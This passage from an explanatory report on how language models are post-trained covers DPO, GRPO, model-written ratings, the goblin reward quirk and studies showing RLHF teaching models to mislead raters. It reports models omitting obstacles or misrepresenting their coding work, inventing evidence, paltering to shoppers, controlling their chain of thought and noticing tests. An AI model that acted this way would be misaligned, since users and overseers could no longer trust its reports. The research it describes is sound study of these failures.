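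| Direct preference optimisation | 200,000 pairs | A better and a worse answer to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | Maths, code, precise instructions and general chat |

The first three stages of Olmo's training teach it to predict text, and the last three turn it into an assistant. The training data includes 200,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Ettinger and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, rather than having raters compare the two. Further training to imitate the larger model's answers made Olmo worse, but learning from the contrast between the two models improved it.

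In the last stage, a program compared maths answers with known solutions, ran code against tests and checked whether responses followed instructions such as a word limit. Another language model scored open-ended chat responses. People had written many of the prompts and chosen the mixture of tasks, but this stage wasn't RLHF in the strict sense, because the reward used no human comparisons.

The Institute released an improved version, Olmo 3.1, in December 2025, about three weeks after the original. It had continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days without repeating any earlier stage. Scores rose by about 5 points on a maths competition and about 20 on a test of following precise instructions. A commercial developer could produce new versions this way every few weeks, without new human ratings.

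DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning for R1, its reasoning model from January 2025. It used rewards from automatic checks throughout, but added its preference-based reward only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with that reward could lead the model to exploit it. Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimisation, which gives developers a practical reason to limit preference rewards. DeepSeek's preferences came from a model's judgements rather than from people.

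### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Meta used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for Llama 3, as did the Allen Institute for Olmo 3. Researchers at Stanford published the method in 2023. It follows from the ideal policy for InstructGPT's objective,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $Z$ the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

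$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

So anyone who knows the ideal policy can work out the reward it maximises, apart from the last term. That term is hard to calculate, because $Z$ adds up every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

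The developer replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and fits it to the recorded choices, using the same loss as for a reward model. The policy's probabilities replace the separate reward model, and the policy doesn't need to generate answers during training.

At the start the policy equals $\pi_0$, so the formula gives 50% and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

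The loss falls by the same amount if the preferred answer becomes half as probable as before and the other an eighth as probable. The probability they lose goes to answers that nobody compared, which could be better or worse, and the loss doesn't distinguish the two cases. Standard RLHF can at least score new answers as the policy starts to write them, though the reward model may score them inaccurately.

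Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs of responses with one marked as better, and the formula is the same however that choice is made. Human annotators made it for Llama 3, while Olmo used a rule that the larger model's response is the better one.

### Ratings written by a model

In late 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method that replaces some human raters with a model. The developer writes a list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful reply. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten versions. Then a model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits one of the principles. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, just as it would use human comparisons.

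The judging model gives a probability as well as a choice. If it gives answer A an 80% chance of being the better one, the reward model learns to predict 80%, whereas a single human comparison records only a win for A. The judging model is also inexpensive and can run at any hour, so a developer can change a principle and have new comparisons the same day. Human raters would have needed weeks at the rate of Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022.

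People write the principles and decide whether the results are acceptable. In Anthropic's original version, they also supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness, and the model judged only harmlessness. A few people writing a page of principles can therefore influence training more than thousands of raters choosing between answers. If the developer publishes the principles, the values behind the training are easier to inspect, but the model acting as judge still has to interpret them.

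A judging model's mistakes are also more uniform than human raters'. If each of 100 raters independently has a 40% chance of being fooled by a polished but wrong answer, a majority will be right about 97% of the time. A judging model that misjudges the answer once will probably misjudge it every time the developer runs it. The difference is smaller in practice because real raters share misconceptions too. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the policy, since developers often build both from similar models.

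### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers can check whether a maths answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Researchers call a reward based on this kind of check a verifiable reward. Developers often combine it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek published in 2024.

GRPO does without the value function that PPO uses to estimate future reward. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the others:

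$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the two right ones earn 1 point each while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right solution has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The program makes every token in the right solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. As in PPO, the program limits how far the policy can move before the policy writes new solutions.

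| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. Developers therefore look for problems it solves some of the time, and have to keep replacing them as it improves.

GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate inventions, and GRPO works just as well with scores from a reward model. With such scores, however, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a difference that is probably noise. Suppose a reward model gives seven answers 2.00 points and the eighth 2.01. The eighth answer's advantage is 2.65, the same as for the only correct solution to a hard problem. Ettinger and colleagues left the division out for Olmo 3. Without it, the only correct solution would have an advantage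 of 0.875, and the answer with 2.01 points would have about 0.009.

People apply their judgement before training starts, when they choose the problems, write the reference answers and decide what the tests cover. If the tests for a sorting program contain only positive numbers, a program that mishandles negative ones still earns full marks. The check covers only the result, so a solution that reaches the right number through a false statement earns the same reward as a sound one.

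### Grading against a rubric

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a model check the chatbot's answer against each criterion. OpenAI did this in the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, which trained models on traits such as truthfulness.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, shows how a rubric for a programming test turns criteria into a score. Experienced maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change to their code. A solution's score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, or 0 if it fails a "blocking" criterion. Cognition built the test to measure models rather than train them, but a developer could use the same kind of score as a reward.

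For a question about a rash, the rubric might give 4 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for naming the likely causes, 2 for asking about fever and 1 for staying under 200 words. An answer that meets every criterion except the one about fever scores 8 out of 10. If it also recommends a dangerous dose and the rubric has a blocking criterion for that, it scores 0.

Unlike a rater's choice between two answers, a rubric shows how much each point counts, and doctors can write one without seeing the model's answers. But training rewards the policy only for what the rubric covers. An answer that invents a statistic about rashes would still score 8 unless one of the criteria covers invented facts and the grader can recognise them.

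### From cold to overfamiliar

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some mourned the old one. OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days. On August 15, it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question", and that its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

OpenAI had penalised sycophancy in GPT-5's training, after the withdrawn GPT-4o update that April. The penalty may also have removed the warmth, since a grader could easily mistake friendliness for flattery. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that isolates the penalty's effect.

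Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from a software fault rather than from training. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a fast model and a reasoning model, with a switch that chose between them for each request. The switch broke on the first day, and Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. The fault therefore affected the comparisons users made with GPT-4o that day.

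In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 as "warmer" and gave users more ways to customise ChatGPT's tone. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users now had the opposite complaint, that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked the company to include those words in its search. Since the launch, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

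### A reward that favoured goblins

These numbers didn't alarm OpenAI at first, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. The company found that they clustered in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, Nerdy, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and not to take itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

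The system prompt partly explained this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. So OpenAI used Codex to compare answers written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward that encouraged the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

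OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers made this worse. Playful answers earned high rewards and some mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, as well as suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

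The reward advantage for goblins could have been tiny. In the ideal-policy formula, a rare habit becomes 2.75 times as common (a rise of 175%) when its reward advantage is about equal to $\beta$. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, that advantage is 0.02 points, which corresponds to people preferring the goblin version 50.5% of the time. No one reading pairs of answers would notice such a preference. OpenAI hasn't published its current settings, and the 175% rise may have had other causes, so this calculation shows only that a tiny preference could be enough.

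OpenAI had better evidence here than for GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it compared answers to the same tasks and tracked the goblin habit during training. But the comparison doesn't prove that the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself, because answers containing it were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI also didn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared.

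It also isn't clear that this was RLHF, because OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether people or a model supplied the scores. In either case, by rewarding one trait the developer also got another that happened to accompany it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and its mentions of goblins increased again even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a quick fix in Codex, OpenAI added a line to the hidden instructions telling the model not to mention goblins, and it published a command for users who wanted to remove that line.

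Reinforcement learning had a more serious side effect in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that as this training went on, the model got better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and was still looking for the cause in September 2026.

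### GPT-6.2 and the missing obstacles

Astra was also more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to report problems. In a test where the model needed web search but the search tool didn't work, Sol failed to mention the fault about ten times as often as Astra. Sol also misrepresented its coding work about four times as often.

Part of that progress was lost in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on November 17. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, listed this among the system card's main findings. He argued that even unchanged scores meant losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading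 and the challenge to grow.

If an agent updates a report from five files and doesn't tell the user that one was missing, the user may send out the wrong totals, even if every sentence in the agent's summary is true. A reward that checks the statements in an answer for errors would miss the omission, and so would a rater who sees only the summary.

Brevity may be one contributor. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reported that the new model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI advised developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". If training rewards shorter reports, a sentence about a missing file would be penalised for adding length and would also make the result look less complete. This is only a guess, and testing it would require comparing reports of equal length from both models.

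The advice about prompts also shows that the same instruction can have a different effect on another model. A business that told GPT-6 Astra to be concise might have got three useful paragraphs, but the same words could make GPT-6.2 too brief.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions in Codex. It was already relying on instructions for this in September, when it noted that it had run Astra's honesty tests without the standard prompt that discourages such deception in its own products. The tests therefore show the model's habits after training alone, while Codex users see those habits partly corrected by OpenAI's instructions. Customers who build their own products on GPT-6.2 have to supply such instructions themselves.

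### How much instructions can do

Anthropic made a similar repair to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after finding that the model responded less well than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room to improve on child safety. Updating a few lines of the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed these problems, and Anthropic planned to address them through training in later models. Opus 5, released the following month, also handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the API without a system prompt.

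OpenAI's tests of Astra allow a rough comparison between the effect of instructions and the effect of a new model. The models worked in simulated email, sales and project software, on tasks designed to induce mistakes. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy specifying when the model should stop and ask for the user's approval.

| Unwanted outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
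|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Adding the policy to the old model reduced unauthorised transactions nearly as much as switching to the new model did, but switching did much more to reduce data leaks. "Ask before you buy" is an easy rule to state and follow, while recognising which information is sensitive takes more judgement. The comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the policy from the effect of training, because how well an instruction works depends on how well the model has learned to follow it, and OpenAI trains Astra to follow the policy and may well have trained Sol in a similar way.

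### Changes around the model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but they can answer the same question differently because Fable has extra classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Through the API, a flagged request fails by default. If Fable suddenly seems worse at a biology question, the answer may have come from Opus 4.8, and making a classifier more sensitive could create the same impression overnight. Anthropic had already changed how one of these safeguards worked by June 11, when it revised the system card.

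Even a precise model name can cover more than one version. OpenAI explained in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations was "slightly different" from the one in Codex and the API. The published scores were for the Codex and API version.

Refusals can change just as fast. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by an independent biosecurity group, which asked the model for help with evading the screening that is meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. With OpenAI's outer safeguards switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and an updated variant refused every request. The group had delivered its first findings on October 30 and received new configurations on November 6. (With the full safeguards on, all variants refused throughout.)

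The variants that SecureBio tested shared the same underlying checkpoint, which suggests that OpenAI changed the refusals without retraining the model. It may have adjusted a setting created during training, which someone at OpenAI could do in an afternoon. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals could be made more conservative for users the company considers high-risk. According to the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI also adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries after they became easier to trick into giving forbidden answers.

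New pretraining is the slowest of these causes, but it can bring the largest changes, which reach users on a single day. Astra was a new model rather than a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.6. In an internal test, its rate of misleading claims about its own abilities was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits Astra's progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, so outsiders can't attribute the improvement to any one of them.

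### Shorter intervals between releases

Chen and colleagues compared two GPT-4 snapshots from 2023 that were three months apart. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released a new or updated model about every 19 days. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented two cheaper models trained with methods similar to Astra's. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to both two weeks later, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

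| Date in 2026 | Release or published update |
|---|---|
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| October 7 | Updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol, which also came out that autumn. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI released its two models on September 22, about an hour after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and that two other companies had released models the day before.

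Competition affects how often developers change their models and how long they test them first. It doesn't alter a model's weights, so it isn't an alternative to RLHF in the way that a system prompt is. The near-simultaneous releases suggest that companies watch each other's timing, though they could have picked the same day by chance.

Developers can also keep changing a model until just before its release. Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed. He didn't deny that the models still needed work on ease of use. A new round of human comparisons is hard to fit into four days,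 but developers could write new instructions, switch to a different checkpoint or do a short training run.

Late changes also mean that the model tested may differ slightly from the one people get. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, just as that last period of changes was beginning, though the changes may not have affected anything SecureBio had tested. For GPT-6 Astra, the outside evaluator Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, partly because it had so little time and partly because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

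## Experiments in which human raters rewarded false answers

InstructGPT's labellers, Anthropic's crowdworkers and ChatGPT's users could reward an answer for being true only when they could tell that it was true. A model trained on such judgements can raise its score by being right more often or by seeming right more often. Several research teams have tried to measure which of these happens, but some of the best-known results are now in doubt.

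### Two ways to win approval

Suppose a policy answers a share $q$ of its questions correctly, and raters accept a share $t$ of its true answers and a share $f$ of its false ones. The share of all its answers that they accept is

$$A = qt + (1-q)f$$

Greater accuracy raises approval only if $t$ is larger than $f$, that is, if the share of true answers that raters reject and the share of false answers they accept add up to less than 100%. Making false answers more convincing raises approval whether or not this condition holds, as long as the policy still gives some false answers.

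| Policy | Right answers | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| After becoming more accurate | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| After becoming more convincing | 60% | 90% | 60% | 78% |

The last two policies earn the same reward, so training favours whichever is easier to learn. For facts the model never learned, sounding sure is easier. Persuasion also weakens the incentive to be accurate. An extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by 0.6 points for the policy in the first row, but by only 0.3 points for the one in the last row.

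Raters can discourage a model from admitting ignorance in the same way. If they accept "I don't know" 20% of the time and a confident wrong answer 30% of the time, the model earns more reward by guessing, even if every guess is wrong.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) derives a stricter condition for a learner that confuses fluency with accuracy. To ensure that the learner does not get stuck bluffing, or giving fluent false answers, whatever its starting behaviour, raters must accept more than half of the truthful answers and fewer than half of the false ones. The learner assumes that if bluffs win approval 60% of the time, truthful answers must win it 40% of the time. Suppose raters actually accept 80% of truthful answers and 60% of bluffs. A learner that starts out bluffing more than 75% of the time mostly sees bluffs succeed and continues, although telling the truth would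 earn more approval.

Xu and colleagues report that six families of models behaved as their theory predicts. But PPO and GRPO adjust a policy using the scores of answers it has generated, so a policy that generates both kinds of answer should be able to learn which kind scores better. The simpler condition is therefore probably the better guide to RLHF.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known solutions.

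In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

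They used models with about 7 billion weights, a Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They fine-tuned both on example solutions, which gave them the "before" versions, and then trained these with PPO on three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts.
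- For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

The programming reward therefore approximated human raters' verdicts without using their ratings. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the raters themselves.

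The final judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
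| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.)

Wen and colleagues report that real accuracy barely improved. For the general reading reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points. Combined with the rise in approval and in raters' errors, this implies that out of every 100 answers, raters approved about nine more wrong ones than before, while the number of right ones they approved stayed almost the same.

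The task-specific reward had an even worse result. Raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. If the model was right on half of the questions, the figures imply that raters accepted about 48% of its true answers and 65% of its false ones, compared with 55% and 41% before RLHF. The raters therefore went from favouring true answers to favouring false ones, and a developer who collected new ratings from them at that point would have been rewarding the model for wrong answers.

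### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals. The trained model picked the wrong answer and supported it with quotations full of invented figures about the benefits to the British and Australian economies. A rater accepted the answer, citing those figures. The trained model also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even raters who checked the text.

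The model's arguments also became more consistent. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which exposed its faulty reasoning. After training, the model defended the same option throughout, and the flaws were harder to spot.

On programming tasks, raters wrote three to five tests for a program, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one the rater tried. The trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set. It was also harder to read, with nested loops and no separate functions, so the rater had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In general, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to follow and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters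 look for first.

All of this can happen without a model intending to deceive anyone. If raters catch inconsistent arguments but miss false ones that are consistent, the reward favours consistency, which helps a wrong answer as much as a right one.

### Rushed raters and faulty code

Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because raters tried at least as hard with the trained model. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions. In programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates also rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming.

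The three-minute time limit is a stronger objection. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so raters would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish one. They could only skim or search for the relevant part, so they had to rely on the model's argument. With half an hour they would surely have caught more errors, though Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits.

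But short judgements are common in practice. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use feedback from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each comparison. The experiment also partly tested slower judgement, because the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The policy trained with that model still misled the final raters, so more careful training data didn't solve the problem on its own, at least when the people checking the result were in a hurry.

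As a control, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted grew much less than it had under the flawed reward. The researchers concluded that their training code worked and that the flawed reward had taught the models to persuade.

That second conclusion is now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and experiments. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and that these bugs may largely explain a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

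This is the most serious objection to the study. The control run shows that the code could improve accuracy when given a perfect reward, but not that the ordinary runs had a fair chance to do so. A policy that can't easily become more accurate can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. The raters' mistakes still show that people can be worse than chance at judging a fluent argument in three minutes. But the large increases in the table are no longer good estimates of what normal RLHF does.

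Chandna and colleagues don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That follows from the formula for approval, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows a reward favouring agreeable answers in practice. It remains uncertain how strong the effect is when the training works properly.

### A shopping assistant that ignored its own data

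An answer can mislead without containing a false statement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They looked for four kinds of it:

- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent language with no substance, such as praising a car for its "style, charm, and adventure".
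- *Paltering* uses true statements to mislead, for example by mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risk.
- *Weasel words* avoid a definite claim, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- *Unverified claims* state something confidently without evidence.

Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the answers. People found the categories hard to apply and agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. o3-mini matched the majority of them 70 to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of them agreed. The figures below are therefore better evidence of an increase in misleading language than of its exact frequency.

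Liang and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on three benchmarks. *Marketplace* has 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps someone shop. *BullshitEval* has 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and *Political Neutrality* covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

| Increase after RLHF | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
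| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Satisfaction also rose. In Marketplace, more than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top rating, an increase of 48%. Misleading language increased much less on the other two benchmarks. That makes sense, because the models had learned from consultations like those in Marketplace, where an optimistic answer pleases the customer immediately.

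The most revealing test used 3,600 versions of the shopping scenarios. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant's product data showed about the cheapest item. This is how often a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights claimed that the item had the feature:

| Assistant's product data | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
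| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the data didn't specify the feature, 62.3% of the original model's responses included a statement that the answer was unknown. After training, 9.7% did. The model was rewarded for giving customers the good news they wanted before they could find out it was wrong.

Had the training confused the model about the products, or had it stopped reporting what it knew? To find out, Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about each item and took the probability of its answer as its belief. They then calculated the correlation $r$ between these beliefs and what it told the customer, and defined a "Bullshit Index":

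$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

Suppose the model gives four televisions probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of having an 8K screen. If it claims that only the first two have one, the index is 0.01. If it claims that the third does too, the index rises to 0.35. If it claims that only the first and last do, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score close to 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. The index measures only indifference to the truth, so the sign of $r$ is needed to tell whether a model is honest or lying.

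RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model still largely had the right information but had become less committed to reporting it. This fits the claims in the table, since the prompt contained the correct data. The measure of belief is less reliable, because post-training can distort the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice answers, as GPT-4's results showed. Part of the change might therefore come from the measuring method.

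Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues scored each customer's decision at −1 if the item didn't meet their needs, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable item at the lowest price. Paltering answers lowered this score by an average of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after. The harm from unverified claims hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53.

Like RLHF, some prompts increased misleading language. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason before answering raised its empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%. Telling it to serve a company's interests as well as the user's raised its unverified claims by 26.1%.

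#### Who the raters were

No human raters took part in the training. The models came from an earlier paper by nearly the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights played the customer and chose between answers. The assistants had 7 or 8 billion weights, and their base models date from 2023 and 2024. On its own, *Machine Bullshit* shows that a small model learned to make false claims that led a larger model to choose its answers.

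*RLHS* includes a study in which 200 people shopped with the help of one of two assistants. One had learned from immediate ratings, as in ordinary RLHF. The other had learned from ratings given after the simulated customer found out something about how the purchase turned out.

| Result | Immediate ratings | Ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
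| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, although one gave them much worse advice. They made the same kind of mistake as the simulated customer, so the finding doesn't depend on using a model as the rater, at least for shopping questions where customers couldn't check the product themselves.

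A model can apparently learn to oversell televisions without becoming much less accurate on unrelated questions. On the hallucination tests in the TrustLLM benchmark, where higher scores are better, the shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the original model. The assistant trained on later ratings scored 0.50.

### When imitation does most of the damage

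Wen and colleagues started with models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so their comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning but can't show how that earlier stage affects truthfulness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2025), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju tested models before supervised fine-tuning, after it, and after subsequent training with either PPO or DPO. The models were the original Llama and three sizes of Pythia, an open family of research models, and had between 1.4 and 7 billion weights. They were trained on about 100,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons from 2022.

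| Trait | Average change after PPO or DPO | Where most of the change occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Negligible | – |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Recognising wrongdoing | Improved by 31% | Improved at each stage |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Leaking private information | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |

These appear to be relative changes. The models failed to recognise wrongdoing in 56.8% of cases at first and about 39% afterwards, a fall of 31% but only about 17 percentage points. Calculated the same way, a fall in TruthfulQA accuracy from 32% to 24% would count as a 25% drop. The test was multiple choice, with four or five options per question, so a model could score over 20% by guessing.

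Li and colleagues blame the preference data. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose answers that were generally helpful or harmless, rather than selecting for truthfulness or privacy. The models learned to agree with users, which would explain why they endorsed more stereotypes. Li and colleagues also estimated how much individual training examples had contributed to each change, and the examples they flagged were mostly ones a person would suspect.

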